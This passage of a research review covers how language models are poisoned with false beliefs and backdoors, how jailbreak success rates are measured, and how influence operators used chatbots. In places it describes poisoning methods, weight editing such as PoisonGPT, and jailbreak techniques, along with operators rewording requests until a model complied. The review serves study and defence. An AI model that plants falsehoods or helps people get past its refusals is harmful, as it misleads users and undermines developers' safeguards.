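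They trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country that named the wrong capital, such as Berlin for France. The game has eight cards, each naming a city. A simple program asks the model seven yes/no questions, each about whether the capital is on one of four particular cards, then picks the card that best fits the answers. The program's rule never changes, so any change in its choice comes from the model's answers. The table shows four of the eight models.

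| Model | Favours the false capital when asked directly | Game ends on the false capital, model trained on true statements | Game ends on the false capital, model trained on false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

The models had learned the false statements almost perfectly but seldom acted on them in the game, possibly because the training taught them to complete a particular kind of sentence and the game's questions have a different form. A high success rate on direct questions can therefore overstate how much a falsehood affects a model's other output.

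It can also understate the damage. After the false training, all eight models picked the right card less often, by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points. Gemma's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, and in most of its extra mistakes it picked a city other than the planted capital. At half the dose, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases looked unharmed, but they produced 26 of the 63 games in which the model switched from the true capital to the planted one.

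Tian and Rizoiu then used real misinformation from Facebook about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police said 183 people had faced legal action, including 24 charged over deliberately lit fires. After training on the posts, a model asserted in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson, compared with three of 36 after training on corrected posts and one of 36 after training on unrelated text. Ten of the 12 prompts did not mention arson.

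Only seven of those 15 answers gave 183 arrests. Others gave 13, 18 or 133. A developer who searched the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

A follow-up experiment showed that the model had learned the number and the claim about arrests separately. When the training text gave the correct number, 24, but falsely described the cases as arrests for arson, 58.3% of the answers repeated the claim about arrests. When the text gave the false number but correctly described the cases as charges, none of the answers repeated that claim.

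These results come from research models trained with large amounts of poisoned data. In the bushfire test, the Facebook posts made up 1.76% of the training budget, more than 1,000 times the share in the New York study's smallest attack. The results show what effects a planted belief can have once a model has learned it, but they provide little evidence about how easily an attacker could plant one in a commercial model.

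### Poisoned copies and poisoned assistants

An attacker can also alter a finished model without going through the web. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* tested this with questions about preventing, diagnosing and treating disease, and reported that fine-tuning on poisoned examples manipulated both open and proprietary models. A hospital that adapts a model with data from an outside contractor could be exposed to this attack.

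Someone with access to a model's weights can change a single fact without any training text, using a technique called fact editing. They find the weights that matter most when the model recalls something about a subject, and adjust them until the model gives a different answer. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes planting false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. The method worked across a test set of 1,025 false facts, and the model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

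The attacker then has to get people to use the altered copy. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT. It edited an open model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then published it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a name almost identical to the original developer's. This attack resembles software fraud in which a criminal offers a doctored copy of a popular program. A poisoned model is easier to treat as a vulnerable product than a single false answer is, because the altered weights are a file that anyone can examine.

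Poisoning can produce malicious content as well as falsehoods. For example, an attacker can try to make a coding assistant suggest code with a security hole. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* by adding insecure code to the fine-tuning examples. The victims are the programmer who asked for help and everyone who later uses the program. Insecure code can still do its job, so a programmer who checks only that it runs may not notice the hole.

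### Whether it has happened

In all the studies in this section, the researchers poisoned models they had trained or adapted for the purpose. Tian and Rizoiu say they are not suggesting that any deployed model learned from the bushfire posts. None of the studies confirms a case in which an attacker poisoned a deployed chatbot's training data to misinform its users.

In November 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers taken from misleading websites. Tian and Rizoiu note that the problem was how Alexa selected sources, not its training, although the incident looks similar to data poisoning.

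A real case of poisoning would be hard to confirm from outside the company that trained the model. Since a poisoned answer looks like an ordinary error, an investigator would need to find the planted documents in the training data and show that a model trained without them answers differently. Companies rarely publish their training data, and retraining a large model is expensive. Pravda network sites may well be in some companies' training data, but audits of chatbots can't show whether those sites have changed any model's weights.

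### Defences before, during and after training

A developer can keep poisoned documents out by recording where each document came from and who was able to change it (data provenance). Developers often train on snapshots of Wikipedia, so an attacker who edits an article just before a snapshot gets the falsehood into the dataset even if editors remove it an hour later. A developer could compare the snapshot with a later version and drop whatever the editors deleted. Developers could also separate comments from the articles above them. These measures are less useful against an attacker who publishes false articles on an ordinary website, because a developer who accepted only well-known sources would lose much of the text that makes models capable.

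Zhang and colleagues expect that a filter for improbable text might detect the gibberish documents, and that a filter for toxic language might detect some of the harmful ones. They think the documents that plant beliefs would get past most filters, because they are written in normal English. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has an advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the developer can then take time to examine both the dataset and the trained model.

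Once a model has learned a falsehood, more training doesn't reliably remove it. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Tian and Rizoiu found that further training on text that left out the affected countries did nothing to remove the false capitals. The models gave a planted answer to 146 of 165 prompts after this training, up from 121 before it.

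Training on the true facts worked better, but not always completely. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu had replaced the true statements with false ones. After correction, the poisoned models favoured the right capital at least 96.4% of the time when asked directly. But in the game they picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing, while models that had never been poisoned reached 88.4% after the same correction. When the researchers had instead added the false statements alongside the true ones, as an attacker on the web would, the corrected models picked the right card 82.7% of the time. The 10.8% result comes from only three runs and from the less realistic form of poisoning.

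The last option is to check the model's answers. Alber and colleagues built a checker that picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares its claims with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of verified relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Artsi and colleagues report that it caught 91.9% of the harmful content and that 81.3% of its warnings were correct. The second figure would be lower if harmful answers were rarer in real use than in the test. The checker works with any model and, according to NYU Langone, runs on consumer hardware. It works the same way whether a false claim came from poisoned training data, a planted page or a plain error.

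This works in medicine because experts have already agreed on many of the facts and put them in a database. No such database covers last week's water tests in a small town or an accusation against a local politician. A true finding too new to be in the database could also set off a false warning.

Developers could find out how vulnerable their own training is. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in large training runs, varying the amount of poisoned data, and check which ones remain in the finished model. For full-size commercial models, this would give evidence that outside researchers can't afford to produce themselves.

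## How false and harmful outputs are scored

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Researchers report it for jailbreaks, planted pages and poisoned training data. The rate depends on what they count as an attempt and as a success, so rates from different studies may not be comparable. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried one type of jailbreak on three small models with 50 harmful requests. Its success rate was 96.0% by one method of checking the replies and 2.7% by another.

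### What counts as an attempt

Jailbreak studies usually divide by the number of requests, even if the researchers tried each request many times. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this makes the rate depend on the number of tries, because many studies count a request as a success if any one of its tries worked. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in k tries is

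1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 2% chance of success (p = 0.02), 100 independent tries produce at least one success about 87% of the time, even though the model is no less safe than it was on a single try.

The formula applies to one request at a time, and an average success rate can hide differences between requests. Suppose a single try succeeds 2% of the time on average across 100 requests. If every request has a 2% chance, 100 tries on each will break about 87 of them. If two requests always succeed and the other 98 never do, 100 tries on each will break only two.

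Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in small Llama 2 models. They drew 49 replies to each request at different temperatures, which set how randomly a model picks its next token. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

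Unequal numbers of tries have also distorted published comparisons. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded against a Llama 2 model 89% of the time, compared with 31% for an older attack. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the new method generated 392 replies per request and kept the highest-scoring one, while the older attack got a single reply. With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time.

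A fair test gives the plain request as many tries as the jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B 50 undisguised harmful requests. None succeeded when sent once. When they sent each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature, a judge model found at least one successful reply for half of them.

The right rate depends on the threat model. A propagandist can ask for more versions and keep the best, so the rate over many tries describes that risk better, up to the number of tries a company would tolerate from one account. The single-try rate is usually more relevant for planted pages and poisoned training data, because these mislead ordinary users, such as a resident asking whether the tap water is safe, who probably ask once.

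### What the judge gets wrong

Few research teams can read tens of thousands of replies, so most score them with a program. The simplest program looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every reply without one as a successful attack. Other teams use a trained classifier or a judge model with written scoring instructions.

In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the 96.0% success rate came from searching the replies for refusal phrases, and the 2.7% came from a judge model that required a specific and convincing answer. The jailbreak translated each request into a language with little training text. When the researchers read 50 of one model's replies, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies contained no refusal, but they gave the attacker nothing useful. The judge model was not always stricter than other methods. For another jailbreak, which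 uses a science-fiction story, it found a 37.3% success rate, while a classifier found no successes.

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and specificity is the share of failures that it recognises as failures. The rate it reports mixes correct detections with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

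Rearranging gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 reports a 30% success rate. The true rate is then (0.30 − 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.15), or 20%. If 20 of 100 replies are real successes, the judge correctly counts 18 of them and wrongly counts 12 of the 80 failures as successes, for a total of 30.

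The correction works only if the error rates were measured on replies like those in the study. If the same judge had given an observed rate of 10%, the formula would produce a negative rate, a sign of random error or of error rates that don't apply. Dividing by 0.75 also enlarges any random error in the observed rate by a third.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) measures the error rates of six widely used judges by comparing them with human labels on two sets of replies. The best judge, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It wrongly passed 5.8% of failures in one set and 3.9% in the other.

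A judge can also report nearly the right total while mislabelling many individual replies. In one of Mu's sets, people labelled 73 of the 330 replies as successes. The JailbreakBench judge agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but Mu's figures imply that it labelled 85 replies as successes and was right about 55 of them. The 18 successes it missed partly offset its 30 false alarms, so its overall success rate was 26%, compared with the human rate of 22%. The data are all in English, and each set comes from the team behind one of the six judges, although JADES also did best on the set built by a rival team.

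A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores every system. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems' replies. Another team found a similar problem in practice. Two of its judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful reply, but seldom made this error with other models.

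Repeated tries make false alarms more damaging. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed replies as successes and its errors are independent, then with 50 tries per request it will report a success for 39.5% of requests even if the model never complied. In Nguyen and colleagues' test with 100 tries, the success rate was 100% according to the search for refusal phrases, 50% according to the judge model, and about 42% according to an author's informal reading of the replies.

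### How many questions are enough

Even a perfect judge leaves the luck of which questions the researchers happened to choose. For n independent questions, the standard error, a measure of how far a rate typically strays by chance, is

√(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n)

A rate of 75% on 30 questions has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 90%. If a second chatbot scores 60% on 30 other questions, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 12 points and could easily be due to chance. Halving a standard error requires four times as many questions.

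The questions also have to be independent. Asking the same 30 questions ten times yields 300 answers, but if a chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question, the extra 270 add no information. Similarly, an audit that puts 15 false stories to ten chatbots in several wordings collects many answers but covers only 15 stories.

A large set of test questions can also be poorly chosen. In a large comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for "political activities", a use that OpenAI restricts. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that complying with one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The high success rates may largely reflect models answering questions they were permitted to answer.

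### Answers that are willing but useless

Early jailbreak studies often counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for a translation attack on GPT-4 and found that the replies were mostly vague or incoherent. Their remedy, StrongREJECT, scores how much use a reply would be to the attacker:

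score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A judge model sets "refused" to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. It also rates how specific and how convincing the reply is on scales from 1 to 5, which the software converts to scales from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and any other reply scores the average of the two converted ratings. A reply that says "Sure!" but adds nothing of substance also scores 0. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or about 0.63.

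Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 to 1. The search for refusal phrases rated replies an average of 0.48 higher than people did, while StrongREJECT rated them 0.01 higher. Mu's later comparison, in which StrongREJECT came second to JADES, is independent support for the method.

The old scores were too high partly because jailbreaks can make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained away its refusals, so any change in its replies had to be a change in quality. The jailbreaks that best got past other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's replies worse. The same jailbreaks also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. A persistent attacker who picked the best jailbreak for each request would still have scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on three safety-trained models.

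Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss of quality more exactly. It is hard to mark an answer about weapons, so they trained or instructed models to refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions that have known answers. They then jailbroke the models and marked the results. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

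Accuracy after the jailbreak excludes replies that were still refusals. The highest tax was a 92% relative drop in accuracy, on mathematics, which would take a model from 90% of questions right to about 7%. Other attacks, such as one that fills the input with example conversations, reduced accuracy very little. The model evidently keeps the ability, and some attacks disrupt its use more than others.

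The two studies disagree about an attack called PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target model complies. Souly and colleagues ranked it among the most effective attacks, while Nikolić and colleagues found that it removed most of a model's accuracy in mathematics. The studies used different tasks and scored them differently. Nikolić and colleagues' mathematics answers could be marked right or wrong, but the StrongREJECT score used by Souly and colleagues has no separate mark for accuracy, so a specific and convincing reply can score well even if its facts are wrong.

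*"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) focuses on such invented answers. A jailbroken model may argue against the request, drift to another subject, give instructions that don't work or write nonsense, and existing judges often count these replies as successful jailbreaks. In one example, a model answers a question about making an explosive with a confident but wrong figure. The paper's benchmark, BabyBLUE, has six checks, including one that runs any code and one that compares technical claims with answers written by experts. It adds 100 test cases to an existing collection, 65 of them new and 35 adapted.

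In *JailFact-Bench*, Nambiar and Pöpper counted accurate replies directly. They disguised 99 harmful requests in five ways, sent them to GPT-4, and had the replies that weren't refusals labelled by hand as "True" or "Uncertain".

| Disguise | Replies that weren't refusals, out of 99 | True | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words drawn in characters | 78 | 15 | 63 |
| Base64 encoding | 30 | 13 | 17 |
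| Caesar cipher | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Language with little training text | 81 | 43 | 38 |
| Self Cipher, a role-play presented as a code | 49 | 12 | 37 |

GPT-4 replied to 263 of the 495 requests (53%), but only 108 replies (22% of all requests) were labeled "True". The 22% doesn't measure how often GPT-4 gave harmful help, because an accurate reply can be harmless. The label "Uncertain" covers everything from partly correct answers to gibberish. When asked for software to hijack a car, for example, GPT-4 listed driver-safety apps.

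### When a false answer is the successful one

These corrections for accuracy make sense when the attacker needs correct information. If the model invents a bomb recipe that doesn't work, the attack has failed, although the model has still broken its developer's rules and the recipe might injure whoever tries it. But an attacker who asks for a fake news story wants something invented, so a fluent false report about contaminated water is a success. A judge that deducted points for inaccuracy would score the most thoroughly invented story as the safest.

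| Output | What the attacker needs | What a factual error does |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon instructions | Steps that work | Makes the attack fail |
| Malicious code | Code that runs and does the damage | Often makes the attack fail |
| Phishing message | A text that the victim believes | Matters only if the victim notices |
| Fake news story | A false claim that readers believe | Serves the attacker's purpose |

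For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers define success separately for each type of harm. BabyBLUE partly does this by checking the facts in chemical, biological and computing instructions and using a toxicity classifier for harassment. But a toxicity classifier does not help detect a fake article written in the neutral prose of a news agency.

StrongREJECT suits disinformation better than an accuracy test does, because it scores how convincing a text is, which matters to a propagandist, and because disinformation and deception make up one of its six categories. It can still underrate a vague but effective rumour. The jailbreak tax in mathematics is a poor guide to the quality of fake news, which depends on fluency and plausibility. A model that can no longer do sums may still write a believable story. The finding that many jailbreaks produce useless weapon instructions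 is therefore only weak evidence that they produce useless propaganda.

### Deciding what is false

When the victim is someone who asked an honest question, researchers have to decide whether the answer is false. They need a reference, such as a fact-checker's verdict, an official record or a medical database, and a date, because a statement about tap water, for example, can become false within days. With a planted claim, researchers know the false answer in advance and can search for it. But the search can also match answers that deny the claim, which caused some of the errors in Zou and colleagues' scoring.

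Auditors can sort answers about a known falsehood into debunks, which state that the claim is false, non-responses, which refuse or avoid the question, and repeats, which pass the claim on. Many audits publish only the share of repeats, so a refusal counts the same as a correction. The figures below are invented.

| Chatbot | Debunk | Non-response | Repeat | Repeats among actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
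| A | 70 | 10 | 20 | 22% |
| B | 10 | 75 | 15 | 60% |

Chatbot B seldom answers, and when it does, it is usually wrong. It looks safer than chatbot A only if the score counts nothing but repeated false claims. Someone who asks about a rumour they have just heard learns the truth from chatbot A 70 times in 100, and from chatbot B 10 times in 100.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does nothing as "vacuously safe" and recommends reading safety scores together with capability scores. For misinformation, a test of false claims pairs naturally with a test of true claims on the same subjects. A chatbot that rejects every claim about vaccines would get a perfect score on the first test and fail the second.

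Hedged answers fall between the three groups. A chatbot may repeat a claim and add that others dispute it, or give the claim three paragraphs and the correction one line. Auditors need a written rule for scoring these answers, and they should also report them as a separate count so that readers can apply a different rule. In the Demos audit of Kremlin-linked claims, counting hedged answers differently could have nearly tripled the reported rate.

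Some claims are genuinely disputed, and labelling one of them "false" records the auditor's side of the dispute. Having several people label each answer independently shows how serious this problem is. In one of the datasets Mu used, three people labelled whether each reply was a successful jailbreak, and their agreement was 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. People labelling political claims could well agree less. Claims on which labellers disagree are better reported separately than forced into "true" or "false".

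### Two or more numbers for a poisoned model

Researchers evaluate an attack on training data by its success rate on the target questions and the model's accuracy on other questions. The success rate alone is not enough, because an attack that made a model answer "contaminated" to every question would succeed on 100% of questions about the town's water, but the developer would notice within minutes. An attack with a high success rate that leaves accuracy on other questions unchanged is both effective and hard to detect.

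Evaluators must also ask a clean model the same questions, since an unpoisoned model makes mistakes too. In this invented example, the poisoning targets the model's answers about one town's water supply.

| Test | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| False answers about the target town | 4% | 34% |
| False answers about neighbouring towns | 4% | 15% |
| Accuracy on a general test | 71% | 70% |

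The attack raises the rate on the target by 30 points, not 34. The score on the general test barely changes. The results for the neighbouring towns show damage that the other two measures don't, much as in Tian and Rizoiu's capital-city game. For a backdoor, researchers also need to measure how often the behaviour appears without the trigger, because a behaviour that appears anyway isn't a backdoor.

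### Comparing rates across studies

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. They say that violating the first condition is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the two figures measure different things.

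Nguyen and colleagues show that changing the limits on two attacks can reverse their ranking. When a rewriting attack could draw up to 25 replies per request and the science-fiction attack only one, the rewriting attack led by 64% to 32%. When both could draw at most five, the science-fiction attack led by 66% to 16%. The new rules also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies doesn't explain the whole change. They tested each attack on 50 requests and didn't repeat the full experiment to see how much the results vary.

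*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that most attacks have many variants and papers tend to report the best one. Two best-case figures may not be comparable if one attack works in nearly any form and the other works only with exact settings. The paper recommends reporting how much success rates vary across variants and how far the variants overlap. If two variants each succeed on 40 requests out of 100, together they might succeed on anywhere from 40 to 80, depending on the overlap, which can't be worked out from the separate rates.

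A shared benchmark removes some of these differences by fixing the requests, the attacks and the judge. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published the most ambitious recent attempt in October 2026. Maple and colleagues put 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, to eight models with published weights, first unchanged and then in jailbroken form. Their main measure is the Resilience Gap:

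gap = share of safe replies without an attack − share of safe replies under attack

On average, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap varied widely between models. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. They may be robust, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or they may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asked for.

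Maple and colleagues also found that their judge models tended to mark safe replies as unsafe. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels part of this error. If the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With the illustrative judge described earlier, an observed gap of 7.57 points would correspond to a true gap of about 10. But jailbroken replies often look different from ordinary ones, so the judge's error rates may differ between the two conditions.

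The benchmark's 11 hazards include defamation, hate and several kinds of crime, but not misinformation, so it leaves out much false output. It also tests only single messages from a user, not planted pages or poisoned training data. MLCommons keeps the attack prompts private to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from training for the test. As a result, outsiders can't fully repeat the work, though approved auditors may inspect it.

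### What a report has to state

Nguyen and colleagues list what a reader needs in order to check a success rate, and most of it carries over to false output. For any rate to be interpretable, a report has to state:

- what counted as success, with the rule for hedged answers and refusals, and whether the output had to be accurate, convincing or merely not a refusal;
- whether the percentage is a share of answers, questions or stories, how many tries each question got, and whether one success was enough;
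- how the researchers chose the questions, in which languages and wordings, and how many were independent;
- which product or model they tested, on what date, with what settings, and with or without web search;
- what the attacker could see and change, such as the user's message, a web page or the training data;
- who or what judged the answers, and its sensitivity and specificity on a sample that people had labelled, for each system and attack;
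- the result for the same questions without the attack and with the same number of tries;
- for claims of fact, the source and date of the reference, and how often the labellers agreed.

A usable result might read as follows (the figures are invented). Researchers asked a chatbot about each of 400 separate false claims once, in neutral English, on a given day, with web search on. A judge model labelled 70% of the answers as debunks, 18% as non-responses and 12% as repeats. On a sample labelled by people, the judge had correctly identified 90% of repeats and 95% of non-repeats, so the corrected rate of repeats is about 8%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

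## From output to harm: what is known about the effect on people

A judge model can count a fluent story about poisoned tap water as a successful attack even if nobody reads it. Several more steps must happen before the story harms anyone, and researchers have measured some of these steps much better than others.

| Step | In the tap water story | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A model writes the false story | How often models comply, in many studies |
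| Distribution | Someone posts it, or a chatbot passes it on | Which sites and accounts carried it, in some cases |
| Exposure | A resident reads it | Very little, partly because operators can fake view counts |
| Belief | The resident thinks the water is unsafe | Changes of opinion among paid volunteers |
| Action | The resident stops drinking it | Small donations and clicks on links |

The later steps multiply:

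people who act = people who read it × share who believe it × share of believers who act

If 10,000 people read the story, 2% of them believe it, and a tenth of those who believe it act on it, then 20 people act. Writing ten more versions doesn't increase that number unless more people read them or find them convincing.

### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence on belief comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking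 to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

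| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

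The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, but the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so it is less certain that making more claims caused the difference.

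In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, participants gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the researchers again questioned 2,782 people from the first three experiments. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

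### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Several of the same researchers had earlier studied what makes an AI persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinions more than any other strategy they tried, by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could.

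The same instruction made some models less accurate. The checkers rated 62% of claims accurate when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given the facts instruction, and 78% when it was given other instructions. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that 29.7% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

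This does not show that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. But they also don't seem to hurt the persuader. In the 2026 experiments, participants whose partner had made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied (correlation 0.05).

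Refusal training at the large companies would not stop someone from building a persuasive model. In the 2025 study, the researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

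### What willing participants cannot show

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part and was paid for it, so all of them were exposed to the political arguments. Outside an experiment, people can scroll past a political argument online, and in a campaign an opponent usually gets to reply. Hackenburg and colleagues say in both papers that long, information-filled conversations may be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. People who would never sign up for such a conversation may also react differently to it.

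The outcome measured also limits what a study can show. A person who becomes more favourable to a policy has not necessarily come to believe anything false, so a shift of 13 points on a policy scale does not mean that 13% of readers would believe a story about poisoned water. Hackenburg and colleagues cite separate studies in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, and others in which they persuaded people to give them up. The donations came out of a £1 bonus, so they are weak evidence of how people treat their savings.

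The experiments could understate the danger because of some of their limits. For example, a real persuader could talk to the same person every week, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations keep the effect from fading.

### Influence operations, and whether they needed a jailbreak

AI companies observe misuse at the point where the output is produced. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including networks involved in scams and hacking as well as propaganda. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations, run by governments, state media, political groups and private firms.

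None of these reports records how often attackers needed a jailbreak, but the cases suggest that many did not. A Kenyan operator asked Claude for batches of 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous public opinion, and used the same template to advertise shops. An operator in Bangladesh ran a program that requested 15 headlines and three invented news stories at a time. Anthropic mentions no jailbreak in either case. This fits the finding of Williams and colleagues that most models would write election disinformation when simply asked.

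When models did refuse, the operators often reworded the request or accepted a weaker result. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources. In a Malaysian case, the operator negotiated milder wording after a refusal and kept building the same system. Rewording that works counts as a jailbreak, but it takes little technical skill.

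OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a model that refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident but gave the same operators comments that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Taken alone, such a comment could come from any annoyed customer.

Attackers who want openly malicious output face more resistance. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian group building phishing pages and spyware, but refused less consistently when the group split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Security Affairs' *Google*, a news article about Google's findings, mentions underground services that offer jailbreaks, so at least some attackers want jailbreaks.

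### How far the operations reached

Investigators often rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, where content stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six. Anthropic rated one of its nine cases Category One, three Category Two, three Category Three and one Category Four. It did not rate the ninth, a group of four accounts producing material for Russian state media.

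One of the Category Two operations, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real people. The Category Four operation, in the Central African Republic, broadcast its content every day on an FM radio station that already had an audience.

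OpenAI's cases look similar. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign about electricity bills had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. It placed a second China-linked campaign, which attacked US tariffs, in Category One. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) places another campaign at the low end of Category Three. That campaign's social media posts typically had few views, but its Telegram channels had some 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

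The scale measures how far content spreads, which is a poor indication of whether people believe it. Anthropic placed the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. Operators can also fake audience figures. In the Malaysian case, someone asked for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account.

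These reports also give an incomplete picture of misuse:

- Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical.
- Its view of an operation ends once the content leaves Claude, so it relies on public sources for what happened next.
- According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers may use different companies' models at different stages, and each company then sees a fragment.
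- OpenAI notes that one large Chinese programme favours locally run Chinese models, which companies can't monitor.

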